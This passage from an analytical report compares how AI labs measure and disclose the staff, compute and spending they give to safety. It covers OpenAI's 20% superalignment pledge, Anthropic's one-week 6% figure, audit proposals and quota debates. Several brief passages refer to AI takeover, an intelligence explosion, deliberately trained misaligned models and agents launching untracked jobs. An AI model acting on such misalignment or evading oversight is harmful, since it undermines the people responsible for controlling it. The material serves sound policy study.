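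Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what a sensible lab would do, but whether Anthropic could afford that increase depends on the price of additional chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli assumes a constant price and concedes that this is probably wrong, because extra research compute requires buying more chips or taking them from training and customers. If each doubling of research compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive, the lab would add much less compute, and AI's share of the combined gain would rise from 55% to about 80%.

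Epoch AI's spending data are consistent with Tadepalli's argument but cannot confirm it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. The spending total does not separate research from serving customers. Compute was also growing quickly during METR's baseline period, so research compute explains an acceleration only to the extent that its growth exceeded what was needed to sustain the earlier pace of progress.

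Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because agents had made researchers more productive, then neither gain would have happened without the agents, and it is reasonable to credit AI with both. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a regulator deciding what to restrict, because it implies that limiting research compute would slow progress even if the agents kept improving.

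Both accounts attribute only about 20% of the acceleration to factors other than AI and the compute that went with it, including any faster hiring of researchers. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace of capabilities work with relatively little change in its research headcount, and a safety team that kept a constant share of that headcount could still have fallen behind capabilities work.

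### Rules for a fair comparison

A comparison of safety staff across years or companies should meet the following conditions:

1. Take the safety count and the staff total on the same date. If the company is growing by 10% a month, even a one-month gap changes the share by about a tenth.
2. Apply one definition of safety work throughout, and recount the earlier years if the definition changes.
3. Give safety's share of research staff as well as of all staff, and say whether the research total includes the safety team.
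4. For teams of fewer than about 30, report the number of people and leave out the percentage, since each arrival or departure changes the team by more than 3%.
5. When companies merge, add them together for the years before the merger, or start a new series.
6. Count full-time equivalents, averaged over a quarter or longer.
7. Compare the same functions at each company. Either leave sales, labelling and chip design out of every total, or estimate the outside staff who do those jobs for the companies that lack them.
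8. Report the research compute and agent use available to the safety team and to the other researchers alongside the headcounts. Two teams of 200 are not comparable if one can run ten times as many experiments.

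## Measurements of compute given to safety

Figures for the compute that labs give to safety are scarce, and the best known is a pledge rather than a measurement. OpenAI announced its superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023 and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI much smarter than people.

The plan behind the pledge needed a lot of compute. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then run it on a vast scale. The team also planned to use AI systems to help evaluate the work of other AI systems, search automatically for problematic behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its techniques could detect them. Compute was therefore a better measure of this team's effort than it would be of a policy team's.

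OpenAI pledged the 20% to work on the problem across the company, and it expected many teams to contribute. It described this work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Anyone checking the pledge could therefore count alignment experiments outside the team, but not the filters that stop ChatGPT from helping with crimes.

### A percentage of a fixed amount

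The words "secured to date" fixed the base at the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the pledge was for a fixed amount, although it was expressed as a percentage. That amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Suppose, for illustration, that its total compute has quadrupled every year since then. The pledged amount would be 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. Under the same assumption, a pledge of 20% of OpenAI's compute at any given time would have been 64 times as large by July 2026.

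The timing was also vague. Kahn's Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), quotes a source familiar with the team who said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. The 20% could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth. The table compares these readings, with OpenAI's July 2023 compute set at 100 and total compute assumed to quadruple each year.

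| Date | OpenAI's total compute | Share if safety gets 20 every year | Share if safety gets 5 every year | Share if safety gets 2 for three years, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| July 2024 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.5% |
| July 2025 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.13% |
| July 2026 | 6,400 | 0.31% | 0.08% | 0.22% |

Safety receives four times as much compute over the four years under the most generous reading as under either of the other two. Even that amounts to less than a third of 1% of the company's compute by July 2026.

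A pledge on a fixed base still gives researchers a definite amount to plan around, and it would protect them if the company shrank. The amount OpenAI pledged was also large by 2023 standards, and in Gan's model early safety research is worth more than late research. But a reader who remembered only "20%" would badly overestimate what OpenAI had promised for later years.

### Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

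About half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings. The sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests.

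In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, but one source said a lack of compute kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. The team still had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. A headcount that spring would have shown a substantial safety team but not its shortage of compute.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented the company, but they agreed on the main point and differed only about when the trouble began. Five said access to compute got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, while another said the team had had the problem from the start. Leike, who had co-led the team, also wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

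OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had replied to Leike on X that OpenAI must "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. In the parts of their reply that Kahn reports, they do not mention the 20%.

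According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. The hardware's age matters because a share of chips can differ from a share of computing power. If the team had 2% of the company's chips, each a third as fast as the average, it had about 0.7% of the computing power.

It also matters whether the 1% to 2% refers to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or to what it had later. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, it would have averaged about 1.9 times its July 2023 level over the team's ten months, and 1% to 2% of the compute at the time would equal roughly 2% to 4% of the July 2023 level. That is far below 20% and somewhat below 5%, but it would be enough under the reading that let OpenAI leave most of the commitment until the fourth year.

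OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not yet broken the pledge when it disbanded the team. The argument is weak, because managers who planned to deliver most of the compute later would have had little reason to disband the team that was meant to use it. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI appears not to have published how much compute it has put towards the pledge so far.

### Anthropic's measurement for one week in July 2026

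Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable figure.

News reports differ on what a second number, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, it is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work, in which case it does not measure compute given to safety.

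Both versions are arithmetically possible. If IT之家 is right, AI-driven work used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of more than half would exceed the 6% for all safety research. Safety would also take a larger share of AI-driven research than of other research. For example, if AI-driven work used 30% of research compute, safety would be 12% of that part and about 3.4% of the rest. EconoTimes, however, reports that Anthropic discussed both reserving compute for safety and limiting the compute available to AI research agents. A company considering both policies would want to know how much compute each kind of work used, which fits EconoTimes' version. The 6% figure is safer to use because both reports give it.

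The 6% figure covers only one week, and a lab's research compute can change sharply when a large training run starts or stops. Suppose a lab normally uses 100 units of research compute, and its safety team always uses 6 units. If a training run that uses 40 units ends, safety's share rises to 10% until the lab uses those chips for other research. If the lab instead adds a run that uses 50 units, the share falls to 4%. If Anthropic's summer pause in higher-risk training tasks covered mid-July, capabilities work might have used less compute than usual, which would have raised safety's share.

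Anthropic estimates that safety research used 6% of its research compute. IT之家 reports that the company calls this figure conservative because it did not count mixed-purpose work as safety research. Anthropic has not said how much compute that work used, so the 6% is a minimum. The estimate also excludes the compute that runs Anthropic's safeguard classifiers.

The number measures computing power, not people's effort. Suppose 15% of a lab's researchers worked on safety and used 6% of its research compute. Each safety researcher would have about 36% as much compute as a capabilities researcher. That might be all they needed, or managers might be turning down their requests, as Kahn's sources described at OpenAI. To find out, an outsider could ask how much compute the safety researchers requested and how long they waited for it.

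Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the 6%. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety during its visit, but Anthropic dropped that part. The company describes its metrics as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing labs will require a common method and independent verification. In its September post, Anthropic also describes plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor measurements like this one and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if labs coordinate to slow down, so a higher safety share in a later year could come from a cut in capabilities work.

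There is only one measurement, so there is no trend yet. Measuring a second week the same way would show whether the share had risen or fallen. If Anthropic also published its research compute for both weeks, readers could calculate the total compute given to safety in each.

### The same chips under different denominators

OpenAI promised 20% of all the compute it had secured by a past date, while Anthropic's 6% was a share of the research compute it was using that week. Comparing the two percentages requires an estimate of how a lab divides its compute between research and everything else.

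Dean and Larsen's proposal for public compute disclosures contains an example of such a division. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular company. In the version on Dean and Larsen's blog, the lab uses its compute as follows:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research that advances capabilities | 64% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
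| Customer conversations that feed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The 2% in the fourth row counts towards capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66%.

Dean and Larsen treat research that does not advance capabilities as safety research. The same lab can then report any of these safety shares:

| What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
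|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capabilities research and safeguard classifiers | Research compute and safeguard classifiers | 11.1% |

The highest of these figures is nearly three times the lowest, though the lab's allocation of compute is the same in each case. Leaving the classifiers out of the last denominator would wrongly raise that figure to 11.8%.

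The example's 5.9% is very close to Anthropic's 6%, and the two use nearly the same definition. If Anthropic divided its compute as in the example, its safety research would be about 4.1% of all its compute, and adding classifiers would roughly double that. If OpenAI's compute had quadrupled every year, its 20% pledge, even on the most generous reading, would have come to 0.31% of its total compute by July 2026. On these assumptions, Anthropic's share without classifiers would be about 13 times OpenAI's.

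Dean and Larsen also show the same lab's compute allocation after it has slowed its capabilities work. Capabilities research falls from 64% of all compute to 19%, while non-capabilities research and classifiers each rise from 4% to 11%. Serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, an increase equal to about 70% of the compute cut from capabilities research. If the lab's total compute is unchanged, its safety research gets 2.75 times as much compute, and safety's share of research compute rises more than sixfold, from 5.9% to 37%.

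A lab could produce much of that rise without adding safety compute. If it cut capabilities research to 19% and left safety research at 4%, safety's share of research compute would triple to 17%. Dean and Larsen mainly want to limit the capabilities share. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think this most likely won't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

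### Which research counts as capabilities work

All these shares depend on how the lab classifies its research. Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work experiments that improve algorithms or data, the generation and filtering of training data, the training of more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these activities. They acknowledge many edge cases. For instance, removing instructions for making biological weapons from training data is meant to improve safety, but they list data filtering as capabilities work.

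Westover and Sheffield set two requirements for a definition of "capabilities activities" before proposing one. Limits on the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid them. The definition should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how it applies, even when they disagree about how much a given activity improves capabilities.

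As they point out, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all of these conditions. It would also make every lab's safety share zero. They reject this option because a narrower definition lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and lets them keep serving outside users, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

Their definition therefore makes exceptions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among others. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping one or both of these exceptions. Without the safety exception, a lab's safety research would count toward its capabilities total, even if the research itself hadn't changed.

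The exception for product development also complicates the calculation of a safety share. Making an app easier to use may not improve a model's capabilities, but it is not safety work either. If half of the non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example were product development, safety would be 2% of all compute and 2.9% of research compute. The figure for non-capabilities research can thus overstate safety work by including product development, or understate it by leaving out mixed-purpose work. To measure safety work, a disclosure would need separate entries for safety research, product research and mixed-purpose work.

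Small classification errors also affect the safety share proportionally much more than the capabilities share. If the lab in the example reclassified 1% of its total compute from capabilities research to non-capabilities research, capabilities research would fall from 64% to 63%, a change that would hardly matter to a regulator. Non-capabilities research would grow from 4% to 5%, and the lab could announce that safety research had grown by a quarter.

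### How an audit would work

Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owned it, which chips it used and when, and what code and data it used. It would also name any AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job started. Without these links, an auditor at a lab where agents launch much of the work might find a job that no person remembered starting.

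The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. This would prevent a lab from counting an old chip as equal to a new one, the problem raised by the report that OpenAI's team had the oldest hardware. AI systems and people would jointly classify the jobs, and the company would estimate how many chips had been idle. The idle count would include spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use.

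A third-party auditor would verify the result. Each disclosure would include the method, the chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false reporting carries penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework required under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later moving to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. Executives who faced penalties for a false figure would have good reason to check it before publishing it.

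The published random sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they use, would probably expose widespread mislabelling but could easily miss small amounts of it. If 10% of the compute labelled non-capabilities was really used for capabilities work, the chance of the sample including at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

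Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They wrote the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

An error of 6% could be acceptable for limiting capabilities work but far too large for measuring safety work, depending on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of all compute, an auditor could easily tell a lab that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities from one that uses 20%, but the error would be larger than the example lab's entire 4% entry for non-capabilities research. If it means 6% of each entry, the true figure for that research would lie between about 3.8% and 4.2%, a range narrow enough for almost any purpose. Anyone using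 the audits to enforce a minimum safety share would need to know which meaning is correct.

### How quickly growth shrinks a fixed total's share

Available growth rates suggest that a fixed amount of safety compute would soon become a tiny share of research compute. Epoch AI puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. The table starts with a lab that gives 6% of its research compute to safety and shows how that share falls if the amount stays fixed while research compute grows at these rates or at a slower one.

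| Yearly growth in research compute | Safety share after one year | Safety share after two years | Time for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (assumed) | 3% | 1.5% | 12 months |
| 2.6-fold | 2.3% | 0.9% | 9 months |
| 4-fold | 1.5% | 0.4% | 6 months |

Neither published rate measures research compute directly. A lab's research compute may grow more slowly than its total compute if serving customers uses a larger share of the new chips. Spending can also understate the growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

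If safety's share instead halves in a year, from 6% to 3%, the safety team's compute doubles when research compute quadruples, rises by 30% when research compute grows 2.6-fold, and falls by a quarter when it grows only 1.5-fold. A critic who reports that a lab has halved its safety share therefore needs to give the lab's growth rate too.

A constant amount of safety compute covers fewer experiments on the newest models as those models grow. If this year's frontier model takes four times as much compute to run as last year's, a compute budget that covered 1,000 experiments on last year's model covers 250 on this year's. This is a strong reason to track safety's share of compute, rather than the total, for work that has to use the largest models, such as studying their internal workings. The share matters much less for experiments on small models, which need no more compute when the lab trains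 a bigger one, so the total is the better measure for those.

Growth this fast probably cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, OpenAI would be using 36% to 55% of the total after three years. Epoch AI expects that once the top labs use a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more closely on how fast the industry produces chips. A fixed amount of safety compute would then shrink more slowly as a share of a lab's total.

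Outsiders can now estimate the total compute of several labs, but not how each lab divides it among uses. In September 2026 Epoch AI launched a public tool that estimates the total compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research, training and serving customers. If a lab were estimated to have the equivalent of one million H100 chips, and it disclosed that 68% of its compute went to research and 6% of that research compute went to safety, its safety researchers would have the equivalent of about 41,000 chips.

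## Safety spending, revenue and proposed minimum shares

Company accounts are the obvious place to look for a lab's safety spending. Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares on the stock market. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives the main expenses for the first half of the year. The total was about $17 billion, and the last row of the table shows what remains after subtracting the other rows.

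| Expense, January to June 2026 | Amount | Share of operating expenses (rounded) | Safety costs it could include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 53% | Chips for safety experiments and safeguard classifiers |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | 19% | Probably very little |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion | 19% | Pay of safety staff |
| Everything else | About $1.7 billion | 10% | Perhaps outside testing and grants |

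Neither this breakdown nor the one in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, gives a figure for safety or for research and development. The expense lines mostly group spending by what was bought rather than by its purpose, so they combine safety researchers' pay with other employees' pay, and the chips used for interpretability experiments with the chips used to serve customers.

Anthropic gave 6% of its research compute to safety in one July week, but it has not published how its compute bill divides between research and serving customers. Sacra puts the total bill at $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Applying 6% to the whole bill would give $592 million for safety. If research accounted for half of the bill, the same method would give $296 million.

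The closest available figure for Anthropic's research spending is Epoch AI's estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The estimate relies on The Information's reporting of Anthropic's training spending and its late-2025 projections. It fits the company's accounts fairly well. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of $2.7 billion for serving customers gives $6.8 billion of compute for the year, and the accounts show $4.4 billion for the first nine months. The remaining $2.4 billion for the last quarter falls between the roughly $2 billion spent in the previous quarter and the $3.4 billion spent in the next. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs, so the total research budget was larger than $4.1 billion.

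Less is public about OpenAI. Its audited results for 2025 came out through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than a filing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, but the figures do not show how much of that money paid for safety work.

Alphabet reported spending $49.3 billion on research and development in its annual report for 2024, or 14% of revenue. That figure covers the whole group, including search, phones and driverless cars, and the income statement doesn't list safety spending separately, so readers can't calculate Google DeepMind's safety share from it.

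### Why revenue is a poor denominator

Revenue is easy to find, hard to fake, and gives some idea of what a company can afford, but it can change greatly while safety work stays the same. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. A rule that 10% of revenue must go to safety would have required $4.1 million in 2023, enough for about ten researchers at an assumed $400,000 each. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it would have required $1.7 billion. Under the same rule, a young lab funded by investors could train powerful models while being required to spend almost nothing on safety.

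Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amended filing on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion the company had previewed to investors. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The table shows what would have happened to a safety budget that grew by 30% in each of those quarters.

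| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue growth | Fall in safety's share of revenue | Growth in operating expenses | Fall in safety's share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 144% | 47% | 65% | 21% |
| Third | 47% | 11% | 66% | 22% |

The safety budget fell as a share of expenses at the same rate in both quarters. As a share of revenue, it fell by nearly half in one quarter and by about a tenth in the next, and the second drop was smaller only because sales slowed.

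Non-cash charges and compute prices also distort safety's share of expenses. The third-quarter total includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without them, and assuming no similar charge in the second quarter, expenses would have grown by 47% and safety's share would have fallen by 11% instead of 22%. The quarter also included $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than comparable compute on long-term contracts. If a safety team kept the same fraction of the chips but used those on the cheaper contracts, its share of the budget would appear to fall.

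A lab could keep safety spending at a constant share of its compute spending while that spending fell sharply as a share of revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. If safety had taken a constant 5% of compute spending, its share of revenue would have fallen from 12.6% to 2.4%, even as quarterly safety spending grew almost sixfold, from $47 million to $278 million.

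Prices and accounting rules also affect revenue. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter growth by about $600 million. A price cut raises safety's share of revenue without funding any safety work, and if customers respond by using the model more, there are more conversations to monitor. Enforcing usage rules can also raise the share by reducing revenue. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026. If the safety budget stayed the same, closing all those accounts would raise safety's share by 5% to 8% of its previous level.

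Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue and records the cloud companies' share as a sales expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A hypothetical lab might report $10 billion of revenue this way, including $4 billion from sales through cloud companies that keep a quarter. If it counted only what it received, its revenue would be $9 billion, and a $300 million safety budget would rise from 3% to 3.3% of revenue.

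Measuring safety spending as a share of revenue is most misleading when comparing companies. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were 2.6 times its revenue, so spending 3% of its costs on safety would have amounted to 7.8% of revenue. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, 3% of costs was 3.1% of revenue. OpenAI would therefore look more than twice as committed to safety, mainly because it was losing more money.

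### The call for one third

The best-known proposal for a minimum share measures safety spending against research budgets, which avoids most of these problems. In October 2023, Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined other researchers in calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version of their paper in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues).

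Bengio and colleagues would count a broad range of work toward their proposed minimum share. The research problems they list include honesty, robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also more inclusive AI development and society's resilience to AI. A lab could therefore count much work that is not included in Anthropic's 6%. The proposal does not specify how spending would be audited or how mixed-purpose work would be counted.

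By Epoch AI's figures, a third of Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025 would have been about $1.4 billion, excluding salaries. That is 14% of the company's estimated expenses and 30% of its revenue.

Chinese and Western scientists who met at Ditchley Park in England, also in October 2023, asked leading developers for the same minimum. They also wanted government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. In an interview with CBS News in April 2025, Hinton again suggested about a third, but this time of the labs' computing power. If he meant all of their computing power, that is a much larger demand, because in Dean and Larsen's example lab, where research uses 68% of the chips, a third of all compute would be 49% of research compute. CBS asked the labs what share they gave to safety, and none gave a number.

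Dean and Larsen's 15% cap on capabilities compute, the main proposal of 2026, sets no minimum for safety, so a lab could meet it by giving the rest of its chips to customers. A safety minimum, in turn, places little burden on a company growing this fast, but it also does little to slow capabilities. Raising safety from 6% to a third of research compute would cut the share for other work from 94% to 67%. If research compute quadruples each year, the other work would regain its original amount of compute in about three months.

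### The case for a quota

A minimum that binds every lab removes the disadvantage of spending more on safety than rivals do. Anthropic currently faces this problem. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes from it that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

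A share also grows with the company, unlike a fixed sum. Anthropic's compute bill was about ten times as large in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's contracted commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic has to pay for that compute however it uses it, so it could reserve some for safety without buying more.

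A quota would give safety researchers something to cite when managers turn down their requests. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was meant to do this but apparently failed, which suggests that a quota does little without outside enforcement.

### Relabelling, waste and a shortage of people

Labs could meet a quota by renaming work they already do. China cuts the tax rate of companies whose research spending exceeds a set share of sales, which gives some idea of how much relabelling to expect. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021) estimate that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research that companies reported. Real research also rose, and in their simulations, thresholds of this kind worked better than ordinary tax credits where relabelling was common. If a lab reported a safety share of one third and a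 quarter of that was relabelled, the true share would be 25%, still about four times Anthropic's 6%. But safety research is harder to distinguish from other research than research is from office costs, so labs could relabel more. A quota would need the kind of audit that Dean and Larsen propose.

A minimum can also lead companies already above it to spend less. Since 2014 India has required large companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that companies below 2% raised their spending, while large companies that had been above it cut back. A 5% safety minimum might therefore lead a lab that spends 6% to spend less. This is one argument for a minimum as high as a third, because no lab is known to spend that much.

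A higher minimum share, though, carries a greater risk of waste. A lab that went from 6% to a third in a year, while its research compute quadrupled, would have to find uses for 22 times as much safety compute. In Gan's model, which has steeply diminishing returns, moving from 6% to a third speeds up safety learning by only about 70%. Whether that is wasteful depends on what the lab gives up, and 70% faster learning looks well worth losing three months of capabilities growth. Phasing in the increase, or letting the lab spend part of the quota on outside researchers, would reduce the waste.

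Safety researchers may be scarcer than chips. McAleese counted about 600 full-time technical safety researchers in the entire field in 2025. If the leading labs had 4,000 researchers between them (an assumed number), a third would be more than 1,300. Supporters can answer that labs could fill some of these positions with their own staff. A lab with 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety, would reach a third by hiring 350 more safety researchers or by moving 233 of its own. Moving people is quicker but slows capabilities work. Anthropic's reassignment of 150 product engineers in spring 2026 shows that a lab can move staff fast, but an engineer may need much longer to become useful in alignment research.

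The hardest objection to answer is that nobody derived the figure of one third from an estimate of risk. Bengio and colleagues describe that level of funding as comparable to what goes into capabilities, which is a judgement about priorities. A quarter or a half would fit their argument about equally well. Jones's optimal shares of GDP can't justify the figure either, because they describe a whole society's spending. A fixed share also stays the same when the danger changes. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in an amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, a threshold that brings extra safety rules. Crossing that threshold would not raise the share a quota required the company to spend.

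Supporters could reply that regulators often start with a round number. In 1988 the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, asked banks to hold capital worth 8% of their risk-weighted assets, and it refined the rule later. This reply is partly fair, because nobody has measured the quantities needed to set a better number for AI, and waiting for those measurements would mean having no minimum in the meantime. But the bank rule weighted assets by risk from the beginning, while a quota on research budgets treats a dollar spent on a harmless model the same as a dollar spent on the most dangerous one.

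### What the law requires

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a general legal duty but no required level of safety spending. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance, so someone harmed by a model could not use it to demand a larger safety budget. At the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the sale of new shares would give the directors $56 billion to $63 billion to allocate, before fees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) lists infrastructure, operating costs and staff among the possible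 uses, and any of these could include safety work.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the largest models and had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million was below this threshold, but its 2025 revenue was nine times the threshold. A company covered by these duties must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased models and makes sure that its staff follow the framework. The law does not require the company to disclose its safety staff, budget or compute, or require any assessment of whether they are adequate, and it sets no minimum share for safety.

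If a lab chose to state a safety spending share in its framework, SB 53's ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk could apply to that statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having their management oversee the allocation of staff, money and compute to the people responsible for managing serious risks. These resources must be appropriate to the risk the companies' models pose. The chapter also calls for adequate staff and compute for model evaluation teams, but it does not set a share of company resources that must go to safety.

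The code therefore bases a lab's safety resources on the risk its models pose, rather than on a quota. A lab could comply even as its safety share fell, provided its models posed little risk, and a rising share would not guarantee compliance. The weakness is that "appropriate" has no agreed measure, so the lab makes the first judgement and the EU's AI Office has to decide whether to challenge it. The AI Office receives the lab's full safety framework, but the public may see only a summary. Signing the code is voluntary. The AI Act also binds companies that do not sign, but its article on the riskiest models lists tasks such as evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting, and lets the company decide how much to spend on them.

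## Whether more safety staff or spending has changed outcomes

A quota for safety spending is worthwhile only if more safety staff or money reduces harm. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a scorecard for frontier labs. For its summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), using evidence on 37 indicators. The table lists some of these grades alongside McAleese's September 2025 estimates of full-time technical safety researchers, the only count that applies one method to several labs.

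| Company | Technical safety researchers | Overall score | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 2.66 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 2.01 | C |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2.28 | C |
| Meta | 5 | 1.32 | D− |

Companies with more researchers mostly scored higher, except that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are out of order. xAI, which had a safety team of two or three for most of 2025, scored 0.65, lower than the other four. If staff and scores were unrelated, the two rankings would still match at least this closely one time in six with four companies, and one time in 24 with five. Chance is therefore a fairly unlikely explanation once xAI is included, although its staff figure uses a different definition.

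The share of staff working on safety is available for only two of these companies. Assuming both grew at their average rates, McAleese's counts come to about 2% of Anthropic's staff and 0.5% of OpenAI's. Anthropic has both the higher share and the higher score, but with only two companies, the two rankings would match by chance half the time. Using the broad 4.4% share for OpenAI would also give OpenAI the higher share.

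More seriously, the grades partly measure the same thing as the staff counts. McAleese estimated staff from published work, and the index considers whether a company publishes safety research. Reviewers also slightly raised the safety-framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because those companies have dedicated safety teams, and the index recommends that xAI build a substantial one. A company that hired 50 safety researchers could get a better grade before their work had prevented any harm.

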